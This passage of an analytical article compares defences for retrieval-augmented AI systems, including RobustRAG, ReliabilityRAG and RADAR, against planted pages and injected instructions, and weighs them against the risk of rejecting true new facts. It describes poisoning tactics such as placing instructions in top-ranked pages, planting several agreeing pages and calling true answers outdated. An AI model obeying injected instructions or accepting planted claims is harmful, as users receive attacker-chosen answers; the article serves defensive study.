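With the pages in a fixed order, every rule that does better in one column does worse in the other, because the true and false reports look the same. Ranking can improve both columns only if it differs between true and false reports. Suppose the search engine puts the two new pages first 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. The rule with steep weights would then be right 80% of the time in both cases, because the ranking would supply the information that the text lacks.

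The sampling version is harder to predict. With the new pages in the top two places and weights that fall by 10% from each place to the next, about 50% of the random pairs contain only old pages, 41% contain one of each, and 9% contain only new ones. If the model answers from the newer report in mixed pairs, about half of the 20 answers name Brown, and either name is about equally likely to win. If it answers from the older one, Adams almost always wins.

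### Letting the model weigh the evidence

AstuteRAG and InstructRAG rely on the model's judgement instead of a fixed rule for counting pages, so neither comes with a certificate.

*Astute RAG* (2024) presents its method as a way to cope with poor search results and with conflicts between those results and stored knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes the method's three stages. The model first writes passages from memory alone. It then labels these passages and the retrieved ones by source, groups those that agree, and drops any that seem irrelevant or unreliable. Finally, it writes one answer for each group and chooses among them based on how many passages support each answer, whether memory and the web agree, and how confident it is.

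Stored knowledge is useful against planted pages because an attacker on the web can't change it. But if the model's training ended before Brown's appointment, its stored knowledge can only support Adams. On 1 June, the model would add at least one passage from memory to the eight that already name Adams, and this agreement would make the old answer look better confirmed than it is. If training ended after the appointment, the same method would help the model reject the eight outdated pages.

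*InstructRAG* (2024) instead has the model explain which pages support an answer and which are noise. Developers first give a language model questions with known answers and ask it to explain how the retrieved documents lead to those answers. A program checks that each explanation contains the correct answer. The model then imitates these explanations when it answers new questions. A model that reasons this way could notice that two pages report an appointment in May and the other eight are older. It could also accept a well-written false announcement, and a planted instruction still enters the same prompt as everything else.

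### Results from a single search

Chen and colleagues tested all four defences on RealTimeQA, with DeepSeek as the model and ten pages per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Defence | No attack | Instruction in the top page | False claim in the top page | False claim in the tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain RAG** | 75% | 25% (74%) | 38% (57%) | 58% (35%) |
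| **RobustRAG** | 69% | 64% (7%) | 62% (13%) | 70% (5%) |
| **ReliabilityRAG** | 75% | 69% (15%) | 70% (14%) | 75% (6%) |
| **InstructRAG** | 73% | 23% (68%) | 29% (50%) | 54% (14%) |
| **AstuteRAG** | 35% | 25% (1%) | 21% (15%) | 36% (4%) |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG kept most of their accuracy under attack and lost little or none without one. A version of RADAR without memory matched ReliabilityRAG's accuracy in all four columns. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini. When the top page contained an instruction, plain RAG's accuracy fell from 77% to 49%, while RobustRAG scored 68% and ReliabilityRAG 70%.

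In the column without an attack, consensus reduces accuracy only slightly, but RealTimeQA no longer tests new facts, despite its name. Shen and colleagues say that its public questions seem to stop in 2023, and they used a fixed set of 100 that Xiang and colleagues had published. Chen and colleagues may have used the same 100 questions, since their scores are all whole percentages. If so, RobustRAG's loss of six points is six questions, and none of those questions shows what happens in the first days after a fact changes.

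Chen and colleagues also put instructions in both of the top two pages. Plain RAG gave the attacker's answer 82% of the time, RobustRAG 28% and ReliabilityRAG 32%. In the example with company X, two pages could not outvote a majority of eight. Two pages had more influence here probably because few of the others contained an answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the pages for a RealTimeQA question included the correct answer word for word, so the two planted pages may have faced only two or three honest pages that gave the answer. Two true reports of a change would also be more likely to prevail against so few old pages.

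Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose as they increased the number of retrieved pages from 2 to 20. But Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), who tested 432 RAG configurations in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, found that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the likelihood of including a planted passage by about nine percentage points. Adding a second database, a clean copy of the same collection, weakened the attack even though it contained no new evidence. Repeated old pages could outweigh a true report in the same way.

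Generating separate answers also takes time. In Chen and colleagues' test, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG took about 21 seconds per question, while plain RAG took two. Shen and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware and processed the pages in batches, which reduced ReliabilityRAG's time to 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 for plain RAG.

### Why AstuteRAG scored so low

AstuteRAG's reliance on outdated stored knowledge may not fully explain its 35% score. Chen and colleagues also tested it on two collections whose answers mostly don't change with time, where outdated knowledge can't explain most of its losses. It scored 27.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 70.2% for plain RAG, and 45.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.2%.

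Other results suggest that AstuteRAG's poor score on RealTimeQA comes from how the method worked with this model and this kind of question. Shen and colleagues measured a much smaller loss on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, from 66.6% to 59.0%, and none with Mistral-7B. When DeepSeek wrote biographies in Chen and colleagues' own tests, AstuteRAG scored highest for accuracy without an attack, at 87.8 out of 100, compared with 77.2 for plain RAG. The RealTimeQA score is therefore weak evidence about how much consulting stored knowledge reduces accuracy. To measure that effect, a tester would have to compare questions whose answers changed before the model's training ended with questions whose answers changed afterwards.

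### Judging statements instead of pages

A defence that keeps or drops whole pages can lose true information. A page that is wrong about the chief executive may be right about where the company is based, and an unreliable site may be the first to report a real appointment.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) judges individual statements. A language model breaks each page into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "company X; has chief executive; Brown". Another model rates how credible each statement is before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the system ranks the statements by relevance and credibility and links the best ones into a chain of reasoning. It can therefore keep a true statement from an otherwise poor page.

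The method is for questions that combine several facts, where one false statement can make every later step wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that it beat existing methods on three sets of such questions with misinformation added. Those tests did not cover facts that had changed. Whether the method helps with a new fact depends on how the rating model rates that fact. If the model relies on stored knowledge, it will rate "company X; has chief executive; Brown" as doubtful when Brown has just taken the job. Ratings made in advance can also go out of date, and a live-web system would have to rate many pages as it found them.

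### Most facts do not change on most days

A defender of consensus can reply that new facts are too rare to matter much. Data from Chen and colleagues support the premise that new facts are rare. They collected 500 questions whose answers change over time, and 68.3% of the answers changed between one yearly snapshot and the next. If the snapshots are a year apart, about 0.2% of the answers changed on an average day, and the rate for ordinary facts must be far lower.

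Rare changes barely affect overall accuracy, as the earlier example of 100 companies showed, but the choice of rule matters only when the pages disagree. Suppose a system tracks the chief executives of 1,000 companies. For ten of them, two in ten pages name someone new, and the new name is correct for eight of those ten companies. A majority vote gets those eight wrong, while a system that follows the new pages gets the other two wrong. If the new name were correct for only two of the ten, the majority vote would get two wrong and the other system eight.

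The better choice also depends on how much harm each error does. Let π be the share of such reports that are true, L the harm from accepting a false one, and M the harm from missing a real change. Following the new pages does less harm on average when

π > L / (L + M).

If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half the reports have to be true. For an airline's phone number, where a false answer can send someone to a scammer, L might be nine times M, so more than 90% would have to be true. A consensus defence is therefore easier to justify for phone numbers than for chief executives.

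People are also likely to ask about a fact just after it changes, because it is in the news. A fact that changes once in ten years may get a large share of its questions in the week of the change, when most pages are still out of date. Counting the days on which a system gives the old answer would then understate how many users get that answer.

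## How does RADAR carry a belief from one search to the next, and does it work?

RADAR stores its last answer and compares it with the pages it finds in its next search, while RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG treat every search as if it were the first. Chen and colleagues presented RADAR at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and they believe it is the first defence built for attacks that continue from one search to the next. It stores about a kilobyte per question, whereas an archive of the old pages would take tens of megabytes.

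In the company X example, RADAR would carry the answer "Adams" from its 1 May search into its 1 June search. But if all ten pages clearly address the question, the stored answer makes almost no difference, and RADAR gives the name most pages give. The stored answer matters mainly when few pages address the question, and then it can do harm.

### Comparing the pages

Like ReliabilityRAG, RADAR first generates a separate answer from each page and uses a smaller model to compare the answers in pairs. The smaller model performs natural language inference: it estimates the probability that one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

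These probabilities can depend on the order of the statements. "Adams has run company X since 2019" implies "Adams runs company X", but the second does not imply the first. RADAR multiplies the probabilities for the two orders and takes the square root, so a pair gets a high score only if both probabilities are high. For pages i and j, this gives an agreement score Mᵢⱼ and a contradiction score Cᵢⱼ, each between 0 and 1.

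RADAR then calculates each page's centrality, vᵢ, which is high for a page that agrees with many other central pages. It starts by giving every page the same value. It then replaces each page's value with the sum of all the pages' values, weighted by how much they agree with that page, and repeats this ten times. It then rescales the values so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0.

This procedure gives a small majority all the value. If six pages name Brown and four name Adams, the Brown pages' values grow faster at every step. After ten steps, an Adams page has less than 2% of the value of a Brown page, and the rescaling reduces that to zero.

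### Choosing which pages to keep

Each page gets two further scores. The first is the case for keeping it:

Sᵢ = vᵢ · e^(−i/k),

where i is the page's rank in the search results and k is the number of pages. With ten pages, the second factor is 0.90 for the first result and 0.37 for the tenth. The other score is the case for dropping the page, which is the average contradiction between it and the other pages, weighted by their centrality:

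Fᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ vⱼ.

RADAR labels each page yᵢ = 1 (keep) or yᵢ = 0 (drop), and looks for the labels that make the following total as small as possible:

E(y) = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢ<ⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Keeping a page adds a penalty of Fᵢ, and dropping it adds a penalty of Sᵢ. The last sum adds a penalty of Mᵢⱼ whenever RADAR keeps one of two pages and drops the other, so pages that agree tend to stay or go together. Physicists use totals of this form for the energy of a system, and Chen and colleagues call E an energy function.

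Fifty pages allow about a million billion sets of labels, too many to try one by one. RADAR instead builds a network with a node for each page, a source node for "correct" and a sink node for "incorrect". It links each page to the source with strength Sᵢ, to the sink with strength Fᵢ, and to every other page with strength Mᵢⱼ. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the source from the sink. The total strength of the links in a cut equals E for the matching labels, so the weakest cut gives the labels with the lowest E, and standard algorithms find it exactly. The lowest E does not guarantee that the labels are right, so the pages RADAR keeps can still be false.

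After the cut, RADAR removes any remaining answer whose wording has little in common with the others, and the language model writes a final answer from the rest. In Chen and colleagues' test with fifty pages, RADAR took 87 seconds per question. Generating the separate answers took 86 of those seconds, and the cut took less than a hundredth of a second.

### Adding the old answer

From the second search onwards, the network has an extra node, the memory node, which represents the previous answer. RADAR links it to each page according to how much the page agrees with that answer. The memory node's links to the source and the sink depend on RADAR's belief, the probability that the old answer is still right. RADAR calculates this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

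Let π be the average agreement between the old answer and the pages from the search that produced it. This serves as the prior, the belief before RADAR looks at any new pages. Let L be the average agreement between the old answer and the new pages. The updated belief is

S_old = πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)].

This is the strength of the memory node's link to the source. RADAR applies the same formula to the contradiction scores to get F_old, the strength of the node's link to the sink.

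If the prior π for Adams is 0.9 and the new pages' average support L for him is 0.3, the belief becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. With support of 0.1 it becomes 0.50, and with support of 0.05 it becomes 0.32. RADAR's formula puts the belief below one half only when L is less than 1 − π, so after a search in which 90% of the pages supported Adams, average support in the new pages has to fall below 10%.

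An answer that had nearly unanimous support in the last search is even harder to overturn. With a prior of 0.99, support of 0.05 in the new search lowers the belief only to 0.84.

### Ten pages through the cut

The cut drops Adams much sooner than these beliefs suggest. Going by the beliefs alone, RADAR would keep him long after most pages had changed. To see why, suppose all ten pages answer the question clearly. Two pages then agree completely (M = 1, C = 0) if they give the same name and contradict each other completely (M = 0, C = 1) if they don't. In the previous search, nine pages in ten named Adams, so the prior is 0.9 for agreement and 0.1 for contradiction. The pages about Brown rank highest in the new results.

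| Pages naming Brown | Belief in Adams | Cost of keeping Adams | Cost of dropping Adams | RADAR's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.97 | 0.03 | 5.26 | Adams |
| **4** | 0.93 | 0.07 | 3.81 | Adams |
| **6** | 0.86 | 4.14 | 0.86 | Brown |
| **8** | 0.69 | 2.31 | 0.69 | Brown |

When eight pages support Adams and two support Brown, the Adams pages have a centrality of 1 and the Brown pages have 0, so the only penalty for keeping Adams is F_old, which is 0.03. When four pages support Adams and six support Brown, the centralities swap. Keeping each Adams page now carries a penalty of 1 and dropping it carries none, so RADAR drops all four and the memory node with them, even though its belief in Adams is still 0.86.

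RADAR therefore switches once the new pages are in the majority. The belief changes none of the four answers in the table, because it can add at most 1 to either cost and the pages always outweigh it. A majority vote would give the same answers. On 1 June, with two pages for Brown, RADAR answers "Adams" whether Brown's appointment is real or invented. The memory does not stop a large attack either, because six planted pages would overturn a correct answer just as six true reports would overturn an outdated one.

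A high search rank doesn't help the first reports of a change. The two Brown pages top the results, but RADAR multiplies their rank score by a centrality of zero.

The stored answer can break an exact tie. With five pages on each side, the rescaling gives every page a centrality of zero, and the formula for Fᵢ divides zero by zero. If the program treats the result as zero, only the memory node's links count, and the answer stays Adams. But real agreement scores would rarely tie exactly, and any small difference between the groups could decide which one gets the high centrality.

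### When few pages answer the question

The memory has more influence when fewer pages answer the question. In a hypothetical case, almost all the pages from the last search named Adams, with a prior of 0.99 for agreement and 0.01 for contradiction. This time only three pages answer the question, one naming Adams and two naming Brown, and the contradiction score between the names is 0.9. The belief in Adams is 0.98. Dropping the Adams page and the memory node would add a penalty of 0.98, and keeping them adds a penalty of about 0.92, so they stay. The Brown pages stay too. The model that writes the final answer therefore receives two answers for each name, though twice as many pages named Brown as Adams.

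Chen and colleagues report a failure of this kind with the question "Who won the FIFA Men's World Cup?", for which the expected answers were Barcelona for 2015 and Real Madrid for 2016. Only one page in the 2016 search gave useful information, and it ranked second. When the experimenters put a false page first, that page dominated the centrality scores, RADAR filtered out the page with the new winner, and the memory node kept the stale answer.

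The question is faulty because Barcelona and Real Madrid won the FIFA Club World Cup, and no men's World Cup took place in either year. This may be why so few pages were useful. The same failure could happen without such a mistake, though, because there could be just as few useful pages about a small shop's new phone number.

Memory can also carry a planted answer into later searches. In 2015 the only useful page ranked first, and an attack on that position made RADAR give the false answer. A system that had stored that answer would have started 2016 with a false belief.

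A third failure involved a fact that had not changed. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but many pages led the model to name only Ressa. These incomplete answers formed the largest group and displaced the complete ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that RADAR relies on honest pages forming the dominant group and acknowledge that this can fail when correct new evidence is sparse.

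With many pages, the formulas have the opposite problem and can keep an old answer that every page contradicts. Suppose fifty pages all name Brown, but the inference model gives each of them an agreement score of 0.05 with "Adams". The links between the memory node and the pages then add up to 2.5, while the weight against the old answer can never exceed 1, so the cut keeps "Adams". This probably does little damage, because "Adams" is only one of 51 answers the model has when it writes its conclusion.

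### Why the belief can rise when pages disagree

In the first row of the table, two pages contradict the old answer, yet RADAR's belief in that answer rises from 0.90 to 0.97. The increase comes from an assumption about what the pages would look like if the old answer were wrong.

Bayes' theorem requires two likelihoods: the probability of seeing this evidence if Adams is still chief executive, and the probability of seeing it if he is not. RADAR uses the average agreement L for the first and 1 − L for the second. Chen and colleagues call this the symmetric likelihood assumption. They argue that if the old answer is wrong, true new pages would contradict it or fail to support it. Under this assumption, any L above 50% counts as evidence for the old answer.

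This is reasonable long after a change, when most pages are up to date. In the first week it is badly wrong, because old pages still name Adams whether or not he has left. If Adams were still in the job, all ten pages would normally name him, so two that don't should usually make us less confident. For example, two such pages might have a 5% chance of appearing if Adams is still chief executive and a 50% chance if Brown replaced him last week. A prior of 0.9 that Adams is still in the job then falls to 0.47. These percentages are invented, and the 5% would be higher in a field with many attackers, but RADAR has no way to use such information.

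RADAR's treatment of the prior, π, is more defensible. After each search, RADAR recalculates π from the current answer and the current pages instead of carrying forward the belief it has just worked out. Surviving more searches therefore doesn't in itself raise an answer's prior, whether it has survived one search or ten.

That protects the system from counting the same pages over and over. If it repeated a search every night and found the same ten pages, nine of them for Adams, its belief would be 0.988 each night. That is too high, since the second search added no new evidence, but it would not rise further. A system that used each night's belief as the next night's prior would be at 0.9999 after three nights, and would need very strong evidence to reverse that belief.

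The drawback is that RADAR cannot follow a trend. If the number of pages supporting Brown grows from two to three to four over three searches, RADAR keeps only a lower prior for Adams from the earlier reports, with no record that Brown was the rival each time.

### A benchmark made of years

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR over time on their 500 questions with answers that can change. For each question and year, they collected the top 50 Google results, and DeepSeek wrote a false answer, a false page and an injected instruction. The answer changes at least once for 77.8% of the questions (once for 26.2% and twice for 51.6%). These figures imply about three snapshots for a typical question, so the memory can help or harm only about twice.

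The test moves in yearly steps, so it cannot show a delay of hours or days. If RADAR gave an outdated answer from January to November and the right one in December, a single December snapshot would count it as correct. In a summary for general readers on the paper's conference page, Chen and colleagues suggest that RADAR could make AI systems safer in fast-moving settings such as news feeds and social media, but the test does not measure how fast it would react there.

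The snapshots also seem to differ from what someone would have found at the time. In the published example about the US president, the pages for 2015 include a Wikipedia timeline that covers events up to 31 December, and the pages for 2018 include an article describing that year's elections in the past tense. Pages written with hindsight mostly give the same answer about who was president in a given year, whereas a search in the days after a real change would return a mix of old and new pages.

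The same example shows a weakness in the attacks. The planted page for 2015 states that George W. Bush is still president, so it resembles an outdated page. A false report that Barack Obama had been succeeded would be the hardest attack to tell from real news. Other questions may have planted pages of that kind, but a score averaged over all questions doesn't show how RADAR handles false reports of change.

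### Accuracy over time

The competing defences have no memory, so Chen and colleagues tried giving them one by adding either all pages from earlier years or only the previous answer to the current pages. The table shows results with only the previous answer added, using DeepSeek as the model and 50 pages per question. The attack injected an instruction into the top page, and its success rate is in brackets.

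| Defence | No attack | Instruction in the top page |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain RAG** | 70.7% | 37.7% (60.7%) |
| **RobustRAG** | 59.9% | 53.5% (20.2%) |
| **ReliabilityRAG** | 72.6% | 50.7% (43.1%) |
| **AstuteRAG** | 64.2% | 60.1% (7.7%) |
| **InstructRAG** | 83.1% | 57.4% (32.7%) |
| **RADAR** | 74.0% | 63.6% (17.9%) |

RADAR had the highest accuracy under attack. Its lead was larger against false claims than against injected instructions. When the other methods had all the old pages and the top page contained a false claim, RADAR again scored 63.6%, and the best other method scored 53.9%. When the attack was further down the list, RADAR stayed at about 70%.

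InstructRAG, which has the model explain which pages support an answer, scored nine points higher than RADAR when nobody attacked, because it had less history. With all the old pages in its prompt, it scored 73.4%, almost the same as RADAR.

Whether RADAR or InstructRAG gives more correct answers depends on how common attacks are. InstructRAG leads by 9.1 points without an attack and trails by 6.2 with one, so RADAR does better overall only if attackers reach the top page for more than 59% of questions. That threshold falls to 25% if the injected instruction is in the fiftieth page, where InstructRAG did much worse. Live systems presumably face attacks far less often than either threshold. Counting correct answers may still undervalue RADAR, because InstructRAG gave the attacker's chosen answer nearly twice as often as RADAR, and that answer may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

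The gap suggests that RADAR's stability makes it answer some questions about changed facts incorrectly. On the news questions from RealTimeQA, which no longer test changes, InstructRAG was 13 points behind RADAR with the same number of pages and no attack. InstructRAG did better only when answers changed over time. But the two methods differ in many ways besides memory, and Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for questions whose answers had just changed and those whose answers had stayed the same. Those two figures would show directly whether RADAR keeps old answers too long.

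The pattern also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, InstructRAG scored 72.7% without an attack and RADAR scored 61.3%. When the attack placed an instruction in the top page, they scored 55.4% and 56.2%. At those rates, RADAR would score higher overall only if more than about 94% of questions were attacked. With Grok-4-fast, RADAR also led without an attack, by 56.7% to 46.8%. Chen and colleagues write that RADAR outperforms the other methods both with and without attacks, but their results for InstructRAG contradict this for two of the three models.

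At least one of the published figures may be a copying error. InstructRAG has the same accuracy (55.34%) and attack success rate (25.46%) in two different tests. One test used an injected instruction and only the previous answer, and the other used a false claim and all the old pages. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments.

### How much of the gain comes from memory?

When Chen and colleagues ran RADAR on the same questions with its memory removed, accuracy without an attack fell from 74.0% to 54.1%. They attribute the improvement mainly to the version designed for changing evidence, but that version differs from the other in more than the memory node.

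The model normally writes its final answer from the pages left after filtering, but with memory it sees only the short answers from those pages. Its instructions are to combine these answers without adding to, correcting or questioning the information, "even if you believe it may be outdated".

On this benchmark, that instruction alone could be worth many points, because the questions do not state a year. If a model reads pages from 2015 and is asked who the president *is*, it may use its stored knowledge to name a later president, which the test marks as wrong. A model that follows the instruction gives the answer in the pages.

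The benchmark's rate of change is another reason to doubt that the memory node explains the whole gain. About two-thirds of the answers change from one snapshot to the next, so the stored answer is out of date in most searches after the first, even if RADAR got it right. Support for an outdated name seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 20 points. An old answer might help indirectly, by showing the model which period or kind of answer is expected. For example, "Barcelona" shows that a question about a World Cup is about clubs.

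Just adding the previous answer to the prompt may give much of that benefit. With this addition, ReliabilityRAG, which resembles RADAR without memory, scored 72.6%, close to RADAR's 74.0%. However, RADAR did much better under attack.

Memory also protected against attacks less than you would expect from the accuracy figures. An injected instruction in the top page succeeded 20.0% of the time without memory and 17.9% with it. The difference was larger lower down the list. For the fiftieth page, the rate was 12.8% without memory and 6.0% with it. To isolate the memory node's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the short answers and the strict instruction in both versions and remove only the node from one.

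In live use, the instruction can also keep correct information from the user. A model whose training ended in late May might have learned that Brown has replaced Adams. If most of the pages are older, RADAR instructs the model to leave that out of its answer. The prompt also forbids explanations and comments about dates, so the user would not find out that two recent pages named someone else.

### Keeping more than one answer

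RADAR stores a single answer, while other systems that keep history store more. Most of them manage the memory of an AI agent, a program that carries notes from one task to the next. They work from these notes instead of web pages, but they also have to determine whether a new claim should replace an old one.

*Belief Memory* (2026) describes what can go wrong when an agent stores only one conclusion. An agent tries an online service several times, gets no response, and records that the service has failed. It then avoids the service, so it never discovers that the fault was temporary. The proposed system instead stores several explanations, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. For company X, it could assign 80% to Adams and 20% to Brown, and a third report of Brown's appointment would add to the evidence from the first two.

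Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory of this kind, called Nous, and found that probabilities alone help little. In simulated sequences of conflicting claims, a Bayesian update that trusted every claim equally identified the current value 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for taking the newest claim. When each claim came with an accurate measure of its source's reliability, the Bayesian update was right every time and the newest-claim rule 74.3% of the time. RADAR's only measures of reliability are a page's rank and its agreement with other pages, so these results suggest that its formula lacks the most important input.

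A system can also keep the evidence it rejects. *MutMem* (2026) stores suspect passages with a signed record of every change in their status. In one test, attackers planted 500 passages in 100 related groups. The system classed the first passage in each group as unverified when it arrived, then reclassified it as probable poison as the rest of the group came in. By the end, it had flagged all 500. The same records could let the system restore a true report that it had wrongly rejected. *MutMem* gives this as one reason for keeping them, but the test did not measure it. RADAR, by contrast, would have to find the two early reports about Brown again.

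### Carrying trust forward

Another approach is to remember how reliable each source has been. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) does this for databases that combine many sources. It estimates each source's quality from the data so far and uses the estimate as the prior when new data arrive. Unlike RADAR's prior, this one accumulates evidence, so a source's long record counts for more than a short one.

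*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that share a memory. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1 and loses write access if its score falls below 0.3. A contradictory entry lowers a new agent's score by 0.02, and the reduction shrinks as the agent's history grows. By the published formula, a new agent would lose access after about 42 contradictory entries in a row, and an agent with full trust and a thousand earlier signals would lose it after about 460. An attacker who took over the established agent could do a great deal of damage before losing access. Like the sensor method that counts disagreements, this one could penalise an agent for being the first to report real changes.

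Relying on trusted sources can also block true reports. Singh's system caps its confidence in a claim based on the channel it came through, however confident the wording. In simulations where Singh assigned the trust levels by hand, fifty false claims from a low-trust channel failed to overturn a belief supported by four trusted claims. Under simpler rules, the false claims overturned it every time. But when a true correction came through a low-trust channel, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

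Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found a more severe version of the same problem in a working memory system. Adding 360 plain false statements, 1.2% of the stored records, cut accuracy from 85% to 30%, and a filter for malicious text caught none of them. Ranking trusted channels higher restored much of the accuracy when the useful evidence came through those channels. When it came through untrusted channels, the system retrieved none of it for any of 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

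### Checking updates against memory

A memory system can also compare each new claim with its stored claims and reject suspicious ones. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on ten language models. The check cut the share of tasks in which planted memories produced the attacker's result from 62.6% to 20.1%.

The check adds up scores for three warning signs: up to 0.45 for words shared with an existing record, 0.35 for a different web address, email or similar detail, and 0.20 for words such as "update", "replace" or "switch". It rejects anything that scores above 0.58. If a shop moves to a new web address and announces this as an update, the last two signs add up to 0.55, so a small overlap with the old record is enough to block the true announcement. An attacker who avoids such words gets a lower score than the honest shop.

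Accuracy without an attack fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. But the memory in those runs held only the original background records, which the check lets in automatically, so the figure doesn't measure how many true updates the check would reject. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues supplied the information needed for the task as a legitimate update. A system that rejected every update blocked all the attacks but got only 2.2% of the tasks right.

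There is some evidence that memory defences do little harm in ordinary use. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on long conversations with no attack and found no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Two of the defences never blocked anything. A third, which judged memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions, and a blind review of 50 decisions to withhold found only two justified.

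Those mistakes seem to have done little harm because most of the withheld memories did not affect the answer. The conversations came from LoCoMo, a standard test in which Singh found little contradictory, unreliable evidence. When a fact has just changed, the new report may be the only memory with the right answer, so withholding it would do much more harm.

Only one of these systems has a direct measurement of the delay for honest content. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied document stores that take in new material continuously. Honest items took 6.3 seconds to appear when the store checked every item before making it searchable, and at most 3 milliseconds when it showed items at once and hid any that had not passed the check by a deadline. When the checker was overloaded, the deadline reduced the number of times searches returned poisoned items from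 34 to 7, but it also hid some honest items until their checks were complete. The protection still depended on the checker, and any honest item it wrongly rejected stayed out of the search results.

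## Can dates, source reputation and waiting separate new truths from planted falsehoods?

The consensus defences and RADAR rely mainly on how many pages agree, but that count can't distinguish two true reports of Brown's appointment from two planted ones. A system could also consider how often the fact changes, when each page appeared and who published it, or it could wait and look for more evidence. The harder a signal is to fake, the more useful it is. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes a defence, points out that a filter checking only a page's text relies on material the attacker controls.

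### How often the fact changes

Attackers can't fake the normal rate of change, because they can't make a company replace its chief executive more often. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much that rate matters.

Suppose a system checks a fact every day. The fact changes once every four years on average, so the probability p that it changes on a given day is 1/1,461, or 0.000684. A false report of a change appears on one day in a thousand, so f = 0.001. If every real change produces a report on the same day, the probability that a report is true is about

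p / (p + f) = 0.000684 / 0.001684 = 0.41.

For a fact that changes every week, p is 1/7 and the probability is 0.99, even if the page looks exactly the same.

A second report helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Two unrelated false reports appear on the same day with probability f², or one in a million, so two reports about the four-year fact are true with probability 0.9985. But if false reports always come in pairs from the same attacker, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.41. Attackers do write several pages at a time. *TRIS* (2026) describes a well-known attack, PoisonedRAG, that plants five pages per question and succeeds more than 90% of the time.

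The last column of the table covers a case in between, where one false report in ten comes with a second page by the same author.

| The fact changes | One report is true | Two independent reports are true | Two reports are true, if some false ones share an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every week** | 99% | More than 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **Every year** | 73% | More than 99.9% | 96% |
| **Every four years** | 41% | 99.85% | 87% |
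| **Every 20 years** | 12% | 99.3% | 58% |

Whether to accept a report also depends on how much harm each error does. At a probability of 0.41, a single report passes the earlier threshold of L / (L + M) only if missing a change does at least 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a falsehood. The threshold was 0.9 in the earlier example of an airline's phone number. If the number changes every four years, two independent reports would pass easily, but two reports that together give a probability of 87% would not.

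Attackers can't change p, but they can raise f. If they posted a false report every ten days, a single report about the four-year fact would be true less than 1% of the time. The system would be right to ignore it, but would then ignore the first true report too. Attackers could delay real updates this way even if the system never accepted their claims.

The system also has to estimate p. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never. A language model labelled each question 13 times, and its most common label became the answer key. When graduate students judged a sample of 240 questions, their majority choice matched the key 76% of the time. The best of six other models, Gemma 3 27B, matched it 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time.

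A system can make the wrong decision if its estimate of how often a fact changes is off by just one class. For example, if it mistakes a fact that changes every few years for one that changes every year, it will treat a single report of a change as probably true when it is probably false.

How often a fact changes can also depend on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma the same questions in two contexts that implied different rates of change. It classified the rate correctly in 47% of the first contexts and 45% of the second, but in both contexts for only 15% of the questions. If success in the two contexts had been unrelated, that figure would have been 21%, so the model probably tends to give the same rate whatever the context.

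The tested models are fairly small and no longer current, and a developer could calculate rates of change from historical records instead. But those rates can also mislead. Piryani and colleagues give "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" as an example of a question whose answer changes rarely and at a steady rate. Twitter had four chief executives between 2021 and 2023. A system that relied on the usual rate would have discounted new reports most heavily when the company's leadership was changing fastest.

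### Preferring recent pages

The simplest way to use dates is to trust the newest page, which takes almost no work. Search engines already rank newer pages higher, and language models also tend to favour pages with recent dates.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance, then rank them again with an invented publication date in front of each. The last-ranked passage was dated 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below, back to 1926 for the top passage. All seven models moved the supposedly newer passages up. The average year of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. A complete reversal of the ranking would have raised the average by 90 years, so relevance still mattered much more than the date.

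The date had more influence when the model chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. Fang and colleagues dated the passage the model had first chosen 1980 and the other 2025, which reversed up to 25% of choices on average. The ten pages about company X are more like these pairs, since all of them address the question.

A website can reset its "last updated" date by correcting a typo, as Fang and colleagues note. Tests such as the one by Hu and colleagues therefore include old claims republished under new dates. An attacker can also describe a false claim as an update, in much the same words an honest report of a change would use. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an existing attack in which the attacker plants text calling the true answer outdated and the false one newly confirmed.

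More trustworthy dates would solve only part of the problem. *TimeMark* (2026) proposes a way to prove when an AI system generated a text, because a provider that simply embeds a date can choose any date. A search company could also ignore printed dates and record when it first found each page. Either method might expose an old page that someone had redated, but neither would expose a false report written this morning, because its date would be genuine.

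### When dates confuse the model

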